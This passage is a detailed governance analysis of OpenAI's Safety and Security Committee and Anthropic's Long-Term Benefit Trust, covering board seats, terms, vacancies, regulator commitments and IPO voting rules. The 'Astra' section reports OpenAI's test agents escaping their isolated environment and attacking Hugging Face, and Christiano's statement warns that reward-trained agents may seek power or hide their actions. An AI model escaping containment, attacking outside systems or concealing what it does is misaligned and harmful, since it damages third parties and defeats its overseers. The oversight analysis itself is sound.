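Four directors are a majority on a board of seven or fewer, so the two departures in March were enough to give these four control, eight months before they used it.

We can't know how Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd would have voted. The dismissal might still have passed on the full January board, since any one of them could have cast the one additional vote needed. But Altman's opponents would have had to persuade that person, who might have warned him.

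Vacancies can also be hard to fill on a divided board. If six directors split evenly over a candidate, the seat stays empty. Control then passes to whichever side wins over one more director, as happened when Sutskever sided with the outside directors. A director's influence can therefore change a great deal during her term because other directors leave.

The settlement then replaced the majority all at once. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, listed ten directors in early September 2026. Only Altman and D'Angelo had been on the board in November 2023.

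### Who has sat on the committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC on 28 May 2024. Taylor led it, alongside D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Six of the nine people named therefore worked for OpenAI, and five of them worked under Altman, the sixth. OpenAI did not say whether the employees could vote.

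At this stage the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first job was to review OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days.

Two outside directors joined the board during the review. In June, OpenAI (2024) announced the appointment of Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. The other new director was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In its August notice, OpenAI (2024) mentioned his team's work on automated ways to bypass the safeguards of large language models.

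In September, Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee and Kolter became chair. The Decoder reported that this followed the committee's own recommendations, so Altman was still a member when it made them. According to Fortune (2024), the committee also gained the power to supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

| Date | Change | Directors on the committee afterwards |
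|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | Board forms the committee | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman |
| 13 June 2024 | Nakasone joins | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman |
| 8 August 2024 | Kolter joins | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Kolter, Nakasone, Seligman |
| September 2024 | Altman, Taylor and the employees leave | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman |
| October 2025 | Committee stays under the nonprofit after the restructuring | The same four |
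| 9 September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | Kolter (chair), Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman |

The last row is based on the assumption that nobody left the committee without an announcement. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were all still directors in early September 2026. If the assumption is right, nobody has left the committee since September 2024, and no member has served on it for three years yet.

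The committee became more independent when the employees left, but it lost most of its technical knowledge. Kolter was the only machine learning researcher on it for the next two years.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the plan. OpenAI changed it, and in October 2025 the two officials agreed not to object.

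OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The Foundation's board has the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors and can also remove them.

OpenAI set out its commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

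The chair of the SSC cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all board and committee meetings as an observer and receives the information directors regularly get. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But OpenAI had made these commitments to public officials who could sue it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would do so if she had to.

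The undertakings do not stop SSC members other than its chair from sitting on both boards. According to the official list in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation's board must have at least two directors who are not on the company's board. The SSC's chair counts as one of them, and the other need not join the committee. Delaware Public Media reported that OpenAI had to add two independent members to the SSC itself, which is stricter than the official list.

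OpenAI had a year to appoint that second director. It added two directors in July 2026, but each joined both boards. Christiano's appointment in September appears to fulfil the promise, since he is a full director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined both boards, but the Foundation's notice contradicts this.

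The California memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. It is unclear whether "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025. If it does, appointing a new director would not meet the requirement. Delaware's version does not include the word "current".

The attorneys general also receive notice of some changes, as the next table shows.

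| Change | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|
| Material change to the SSC's authority | Tell California in advance (no minimum period) |
| Contract that gives the SSC its approval right, or a material amendment to it | Send California a copy promptly |
| New controlling owner of the company, change to its mission, or loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint its directors | Give 21 days' written notice |
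| Significant change in corporate governance | Tell Delaware in advance |
| Appointment or removal of an SSC member | Nothing specific |

California's attorney general can hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to examine the changes that require 21 days' notice. Senior people from the company must also be available to meet with his office every quarter.

### No published term

Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's list specifies the length of a Foundation director's term or limits how many terms a director may serve. OpenAI gave no term lengths when it announced the appointments of Nakasone, Kolter and Christiano. The two documents also do not specify who elects the Foundation's directors or who chooses or removes the members of the SSC.

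The Foundation's board most likely chooses the members of the Safety and Security Committee. It defined the committee's authority in a resolution of 15 September 2024, and Delaware law ordinarily lets a board decide which of its directors sit on its committees. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution, which might show who chooses the members.

If the board does have this power, it could remove a director from the SSC while leaving her on the board. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. OpenAI would have to notify California before weakening the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require notice before the board replaces a demanding member with a less demanding one. Delaware might get advance notice if OpenAI considered the change significant.

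A member without a fixed term also has no period in which she can safely dissent, because her colleagues could remove her from the committee at any meeting unless an unpublished rule protects her.

Of the committee's five members, Kolter and Christiano serve only on the Foundation's board, while D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman serve on both boards. If the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need one more vote to stop a release. One vacancy among the other three would leave the two groups even, and two vacancies would give Kolter and Christiano a majority, much as empty seats helped Altman's opponents in 2023.

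Directors who sit on both boards have a legal duty on safety to the mission alone, so they won't necessarily favour the company. They also know more about the business than a complete outsider would. But they share responsibility for the company's commercial success, and may have to vote against a product they approved in another meeting. OpenAI must train them every year on their separate duties, partly through the company's own chief compliance officer.

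According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors in early September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo was the only one of the six on the SSC. His company's chatbot service, Poe, is a large OpenAI customer.

### What the committee has done

When OpenAI announced the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". He said he had seen no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

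Kolter gave some evidence of this when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. (KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.) According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed a release on many other occasions, and that the company had never pushed back.

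This testimony weakens Weissman's objection, since the SSC has affected when OpenAI releases its products. It is harder to judge how firmly the committee acted, because Kolter did not identify the models or explain why the committee wanted the delays. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

The committee also depends on others to do its research. Its members are part-time, and the campaigners found no public sign that it has staff of its own. The company must provide people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. The board could therefore demand staff for the SSC, although company employees on loan would be reporting on their own employer, the problem Caputo described.

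Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the same court that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of the Foundation, because its committee can overrule the company on safety. But he was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation doesn't do, so he may only have been speaking loosely.

### Astra and the pauses of 2026

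In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

There had been earlier warnings. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about these events. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

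The agents attacked before OpenAI had released the models they ran on, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack. The SSC's authority also covers development, and it could in principle have required tighter controls on testing if its members had known there was a problem.

OpenAI then slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, its next leading model, because Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's safety policy. In August it paused training and testing that did not meet stricter security rules. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, confirmed the critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra that week.

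OpenAI announced all of these as the company's decisions. It has not published any SSC vote on them, and Kolter's testimony in May came too early to cover them. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch story, that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. If so, it must have either approved the release or declined to stop it. The public doesn't know which, or whether any member disagreed. Сизов also noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the security incidents.

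The public record of later decisions is no clearer. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal safety tests. Both reports concerned decisions by OpenAI, and the SSC has published no decision on the pause or the shelved release.

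These pauses show that OpenAI will sometimes slow down, but they are poor evidence of the SSC's independence. Outsiders cannot tell whether managers acted alone, perhaps because they expected the committee to object, or whether the committee insisted on the pauses in private.

The SSC also had no published standard for a model like Astra. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk levels, the company was supposed to add safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level. OpenAI rated Astra critical without having done so, though it had promised an update in August. The committee could still set its own conditions, but outsiders had no rule set in advance to check them against.

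### Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September, the week after Astra's release began. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. There he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. ChatGPT and many similar systems rely on this method.

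He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and was an early trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. He then worked on evaluating advanced models at the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He has since returned to oversee OpenAI, his former employer.

Christiano is keeping his post as a senior technical adviser at CAISI. In a footnote to its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He therefore cannot assess the company he now helps to govern, or its competitors, for the government, and CAISI can no longer use one of its most experienced evaluators for that work.

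The recusal does not cover his work on the SSC. The committee might have to weigh a report by his CAISI colleagues that criticizes an OpenAI model. He may also know confidential facts about rivals' models from his earlier evaluations. The OpenAI Foundation did not explain how he would handle either situation or disclose whether he has a financial interest in OpenAI from his time there.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates.

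He gave two main reasons. First, AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and he thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the past nine years or so. Second, developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power or hide what they are doing. He believes recent incidents show this danger is no longer only theoretical.

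Christiano said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He thinks that companies can do a lot by themselves, including slowing development when necessary, but that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would also take national and international coordination. He was encouraged by how seriously the SSC's other members took the problem.

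Christiano published these views on the day he joined, which makes it harder for him to stay quiet later. If he supports a risky release, people can compare his decision with what he wrote, whereas no one would notice if he dropped doubts he had kept private. This gives him a reputational reason to dissent, which can offset his interest in keeping his seat.

He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a sensible test, but the SSC currently gives outsiders little to verify. Meta's Oversight Board publishes dissenting members' arguments but not their names. The SSC publishes neither, so Christiano could lose every vote without the public finding out.

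### A small pool of experts

Few people have worked on advanced AI models closely enough to judge a company's safety claims, and many of them have worked for the companies. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its preparedness team. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* pointed out that former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI's safety measures were inadequate. Kolter also had industry ties when he joined the board, as chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup.

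The argument for choosing directors who understand safety testing is that nobody else can do the job well. Managers can reassure a director who doesn't understand how a test works by showing her a good result. A director who has designed such tests may notice that the model could have recognised that it was being tested, or that the team left out the most dangerous tasks.

Critics of a shared pool can reply that its members may have the same blind spots and may hope to work next at one of the companies. Competition between the companies makes members a little less dependent on any one of them, because a researcher who annoys OpenAI might still find work at Anthropic. It doesn't correct assumptions that the whole industry shares, such as the belief that someone will build these systems anyway.

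A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a committee has one expert, whose estimate of a risk has an error variance of 1, and wants to add a second member with equal weight. Another expert would be just as accurate, but if the two experts' errors have correlation r, the average of their estimates has an error variance of (1 + r)/2. An outsider with independent errors of variance v would bring it to (1 + v)/4. The outsider is therefore the better choice whenever

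v < 1 + 2r

If r is 0.5 and the outsider's error variance is less than twice the expert's, the outsider improves the committee's estimate more than the second expert does.

Whether she meets that condition depends on the question. A lawyer's guess about whether hackers could defeat a model's safeguards might be ten times worse than a researcher's, so the committee should prefer the researcher on that question. But a lawyer may be just as good at noticing that managers have avoided a question, or at deciding whether a known risk is worth taking, and on those matters she adds more than a second researcher from the same circle would.

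The SSC has a reasonable mix of members on this view, with two AI researchers, a general, a lawyer and a technology executive. Christiano's errors are probably correlated with Kolter's, but adding him in September gave the committee a second person who could challenge the company's technical claims and who might also notice Kolter's mistakes.

OpenAI could reduce the remaining conflicts without excluding experts. Its protocols for embedded assessors, the outside researchers who examine its models on site, cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Christiano joined the SSC five years after leaving OpenAI, which is probably long enough to weaken old loyalties. His government job is the more immediate conflict because he holds it while serving on the SSC.

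## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's directors, and those directors oversee the managers who build and release Claude. The trustees are therefore one step further from release decisions than the outsiders who oversee safety at OpenAI, who are directors and can vote to hold back a model.

Anthropic announced the first trustees in September 2023 and called the arrangement an experiment. All but one have since left. In November 2026 the company sold shares to the public for the first time. The filings required before the sale make it easier to judge how much the trustees can do without the founders' agreement.

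### Trustees elect directors, and directors oversee the company

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove or sue them, so directors have good reason to put shareholders' financial interests first. Anthropic argued that this serves the public badly when a product could greatly harm people who never buy it. The company was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could lawfully weigh the public's interests against profit, but nobody with the power to replace them had a duty to care whether they did.

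Anthropic created the Trust to fill that gap. The Trust holds a special Class T share, which brings no profits but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers for Anthropic who helped design the Trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this power would grow in stages, from one of the company's five directors to two and then three. The board has since grown to seven directors, and the Trust elects four of them.

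Anthropic must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. A warning gives the trustees time to press their directors to stop such a step, but does not let them veto it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions. That probably overstates its power, since the Class T share has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

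The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would need directors willing to do it. If they believed Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise against the release, or replace some of their directors and hope the new ones voted to stop it. Finding and vetting a new director can take months, so this power suits a long disagreement about the company's direction better than a dispute over one launch. Anthropic expected this in 2023, when it said the trustees would mainly deal with long-range issues.

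To use their power well, trustees need to know what the company is doing. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. These are fairly good terms for outsiders, but trustees still have to know what to ask for.

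### One-year terms, renewed by colleagues

Anthropic's board chose the five founding trustees after a year-long search. Since then, sitting trustees have elected new ones, but they must first seek and consider the views of Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms and are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

The Trust's terms are very short for a body meant to withstand pressure. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, and American regulatory commissioners serve staggered terms. In 2023, the Trust's design therefore raised the question of why its terms were so short and why Anthropic didn't stagger them.

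Morley and colleagues wrote that one-year terms ensure trustees' peers frequently re-evaluate them. They presented this as a form of accountability to balance the trustees' independence. They did not discuss staggering terms across different years, which is impossible when every seat comes up every year. The Trust therefore has continuity only if the trustees keep re-electing each other.

Frequent re-evaluation makes dissent riskier, because a trustee faces the expected loss from dissenting, pR, every year. The other trustees vote on her re-election, which protects her from the company to some degree. But if the duty to consult covers re-elections as well as new appointments, Anthropic's chief executive can comment on each trustee every year.

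One-year terms also let a majority of trustees replace a minority quickly. If appointments need only a simple majority, three trustees can replace two dissenters within a year without alleging misconduct. With staggered five-year terms, they might have to wait nearly five years to replace the second. There is no public sign that the trustees have ever used short terms to replace dissenters.

If trustees neglect their duty, Anthropic can sue to enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The lawyers name nobody who could sue on behalf of the public, even though the Trust exists partly to protect people outside the company. OpenAI, by contrast, made its safety commitments to two attorneys general.

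### Who has served

Nine people have served as trustees. The months in the table run from the September 2023 announcement to October 2026.

| Trustee | Main position when appointed | Joined | Left | Months served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | September 2023 | December 2023 | 3 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 | 7 |
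| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | September 2023 | By January 2026 | Up to 28 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | September 2023 | By January 2026 | Up to 28 |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | Still serving | 37 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | 16 |
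| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice, California Supreme Court | January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair, Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving | 3 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist, Harvard University | October 2026 | Still serving | 0 |

Shah is the only one of the five founding trustees left. The founding trustees left at a rate of about 26% a year, compared with about 5% a year for members of Meta's Oversight Board in its first three years.

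The trustees have been slow to fill empty seats. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs filled one of two open seats and the other was still vacant. The next table shows how many seats were empty between one change and the next, with each period in whole months.

| Period | Trustees in office | Empty seats | Months | Seat-months vacant |
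|---|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 28 |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| January to July 2026 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| July to August 2026 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| August to October 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | | 37 | 56 |

Over 37 months, the Trust's five seats were vacant an average of about 30% of the time. The figure is higher if Bahl and Robinson left before January 2026. The Trust had all five members only in its first three months, and it had three members for 22 months.

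The vacancies weaken the Trust's judgement less than one might expect. If trustees' errors have a correlation of 0.3, five trustees are worth about 2.3 independent opinions by the earlier formula, and three are worth about 1.9. The greater risk is that a few people gain too much control. With three in office, two could elect the next trustee if a simple majority of those serving is enough, and that trustee would then vote on later appointments.

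The trustees elect their own colleagues, so Anthropic did not necessarily cause the delays, but the duty to consult the company may have slowed the trustees down. The Trust has no duty to make public filings about its agreement, as loops notes, and it hasn't published its votes, so outsiders can't tell whether Bahl and Robinson chose to leave or lost an election.

Trustees served one-year terms, but on these dates Shah's colleagues must have re-elected him at least three times. Other trustees left early to take new jobs. Christiano went to the US government and later joined OpenAI's safety committee, and Cuéllar went to Anthropic.

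After about seven months as a trustee, Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The ban on financial interests did not stop him from moving directly to a senior job at the company whose board he had helped choose. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with Anthropic while on the Trust, but other trustees now know that such a job is possible. A cooling-off period would reduce the temptation to stay on good terms with the company's leaders.

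### From AI safety to national security and economics

Among the founding trustees, Christiano was an AI safety researcher and Matheny headed a policy research institute. Bahl and Shah ran global health and development charities, and Robinson led an organisation that supports projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The four people elected since come from national security, law, economics and physics.

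Anthropic has explained some of these choices. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said in Anthropic's announcement that AI was becoming a defining factor in competition between countries, and that the Trust needed leaders who understood this. He praised Stubbs for leading large scientific projects across universities, government and the national laboratories. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said Stubbs had followed the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which few physicists had expected.

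Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is less impressed with the Trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

Nobody from AI safety research has served on the Trust since Christiano left in April 2024, although Anthropic's S-1 still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. This may not matter much, because the trustees' main job is to choose directors, not to test models. A former chair of the Federal Reserve may well be better than a machine learning researcher at judging whether a candidate will stand up to a chief executive.

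The directors the Trust has elected aren't AI safety specialists either, which matters more. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. According to Anthropic, he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has at least worked under strict outside scrutiny. But on technical questions about Claude, all three must rely heavily on Dario Amodei and his staff or find their own experts.

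The newer appointments are also some evidence against the worry that self-selecting boards choose people like their existing members. A group of mostly charity executives picked a security analyst, a judge, a central banker and a physicist. But the trustees had to consult Anthropic each time, and the company has its own reasons to want trustees with Washington experience. Outsiders can't tell how far the trustees followed its preferences.

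### The board after the stock market listing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document an American company publishes before first selling shares to the public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the company amended the filing on 2 November and priced the shares at $83. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

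Buyers of the new Class A shares got very little control. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold one Class F share through Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of every director the Trust doesn't elect. Anthropic justified this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a draft of the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

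Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, adds that a majority of the founders usually decides. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders.

The founders also have influence over one of the Trust's four board seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reported that the trustees elect three directors on their own but need the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove a fourth. The article said the founders would probably control that committee.

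If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the matter, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch story. The same procedure applies if the Trust tries to remove this "designated" director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct.

| Board seats | Who elects the director | Further approval |
|---|---|---|
| Three Class T seats | The Trust | None reported |
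| One designated Class T seat | The Trust | Nominating committee; employees vote if it refuses |
| Three other seats | Stockholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | None reported |

The Trust can fill three of the seven seats as it likes, and the founders can fill another three. If those two groups disagree, the director in the seventh, designated seat has the deciding vote. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees can't replace her unless they show cause or gain the support of either the committee or the staff.

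Employees would not be neutral judges, because many own Anthropic shares, which could lose value if the Trust won a dispute over delaying a profitable model. Those who vote may do so through a new Class E share, which carries votes only on limited matters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that holders lose this kind of share if they go to work for a rival. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff supported the chief executive against the board, and the trustees can't assume that Anthropic's employees would act differently.

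The Trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board helped the founders here. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Controlled companies don't need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that can reject the Trust's choice.

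The Trust has also left vacant a seat it needs for a board majority. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three Trust directors (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three others (the two Amodeis and the investor Yasmin Razavi). According to loops, the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least five months, Dario Amodei would therefore have had the deciding vote if the Trust's directors had opposed the other three on an ordinary safety decision.

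Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. Both hold Trust seats and neither works for Anthropic, so on paper they are more independent of their company than the directors who sit on both OpenAI's board and its safety committee. But The Standard's report does not mention a power to stop a release, which OpenAI's committee has. With only two members, the committee also cannot outvote anyone, and one resignation would leave it with a single director.

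### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' voting share can expire. Libnanews reports that a transition begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it, so the whole process lasts about 18 months. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the founders' control.

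If the Trust still exists by then, it keeps its right to elect four directors, and the Class A shareholders elect the other three. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. It would at least be in a far stronger position, because no other single holder would be guaranteed half the votes.

The Standard reported that once most founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors, similar in size, with staggered three-year terms. Large American companies have mostly moved the other way, towards electing every director annually.

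With seven seats, each group would have two or three members. Public shareholders could not gain a majority while the Trust kept its four seats, however many elections they won. If the Trust failed and the Class T share disappeared, staggering would still protect the company from a sudden takeover. A hostile buyer who won every vote would need two annual elections to gain a majority, because any two groups would contain at least four directors.

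Anthropic plans to give its future directors longer, staggered terms, while its trustees must win re-election every year. If the trustees keep their power to remove Class T directors, a three-year term won't stop them from removing a director early.

### Who could change or end the Trust

The Trust's structure was untested, so Anthropic wanted it to remain possible to change. Morley and colleagues describe how people could change the Trust or its rights.

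| Who must agree | Do the trustees have a veto? | When this route is available |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees and stockholders | Yes | At any stage |
| Trustees and Anthropic's directors | Yes | Only before the Trust can elect a majority of the board |
| A supermajority of stockholders | No | At any stage, but the required share rises over time |

The greatest threat to the trustees is that a supermajority of stockholders could override them. Anthropic called this a failsafe. It planned to raise the threshold as the Trust gained power, reasoning that by then there would be less need to correct mistakes and the stakes would be higher.

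The listing changed who could use the failsafe. If the founders' 50.1% counts in a failsafe vote, the other shareholders cannot reach the supermajority needed to abolish the Trust without them. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion, but Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote.

The founders protect the trustees from impatient investors, but they are also the shareholders best placed to override the trustees, provided enough others join them. This is awkward because the managers are the people the Trust is most likely to have to restrain, and the founders include the chief executive and president.

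loops found that, before the listing, the charter required the Trust's consent, plus a supermajority of several classes of shares, to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. Any way for stockholders to bypass the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private at the time.

### Which documents are public

Anthropic published a summary of the Trust in 2023 but kept the trust agreement private. On 7 October 2026, loops was still asking the company to release the agreement, and on 22 October, Bilanz described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. Anthropic filed the agreement with its S-1 on 26 October. Rijo lists it among 33 exhibits, alongside the founders' agreement.

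The company blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts in that filing. The redactions Rijo describes cover commercial terms, such as the price of computer chips and the revenue targets behind Google's funding.

From the charter, loops inferred that the Trust had signed a separate Voting Agreement, which might limit whom it can elect as a director. Rijo's list of exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement that may have replaced the Voting Agreement. Morley and colleagues described an agreement on trustees' access to information, but Rijo doesn't identify it, so the exact grounds on which Anthropic can refuse a request for information may still be private.

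### Is the Trust powerless?

Some critics suspected from early on that the Trust had no real power. They could not read its agreement, a large enough majority of stockholders could override the Trust, and for a long time it elected few directors.

The Trust has since shown that it can at least fill seats. It appears to have elected four directors: Jay Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Anthropic didn't say who had appointed Liddell, but loops inferred that the Trust had, based on the seats the other directors held. The four briefly made up a majority of the board in 2026.

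These appointments are weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic's leaders apparently objected to none of them. Daniela Amodei publicly welcomed Narasimhan. Nobody has reported that the trustees elected a director the founders opposed, or removed one the founders wanted to keep. The trustees and founders may have agreed on everything so far, or the trustees may have avoided candidates the founders would oppose, and the appointments are consistent with both explanations.

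The published rules are more informative because they cover disputes that haven't happened yet. They give the Trust some power, since trustees can choose three directors and the founders cannot easily take those seats away. No outsider on Google's council or Axon's ethics board had comparable power, and Meta's overseers cannot choose any of Meta's directors.

But Kahn's headline is also too strong in calling the Trust "the trust that controls its board". In a serious conflict with the founders, the trustees can be sure of three of the seven votes. For a fourth, they would need the support of the designated director or of one of the directors elected by the other stockholders. Founders and employees could together deny the Trust its choice for the designated seat, and in that sense Mowshowitz is right that they can overrule it.

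Head Topics reports that Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, similarly thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point. In the same report, the director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute says the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive. Anthropic has warned its new investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission, and since November such a decision can affect its share price the same day.

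Trustees could strengthen their position before such a test by filling their empty seats. If the vacancy on the company's board is one of the three seats they can fill without anyone else's consent, they can restore their majority as soon as they agree on a candidate. If it is the designated seat, their choice would show outsiders for the first time how the nominating committee uses its power to refuse a candidate.

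## Public expert panels on AI: the European Union, the United Nations and the United States

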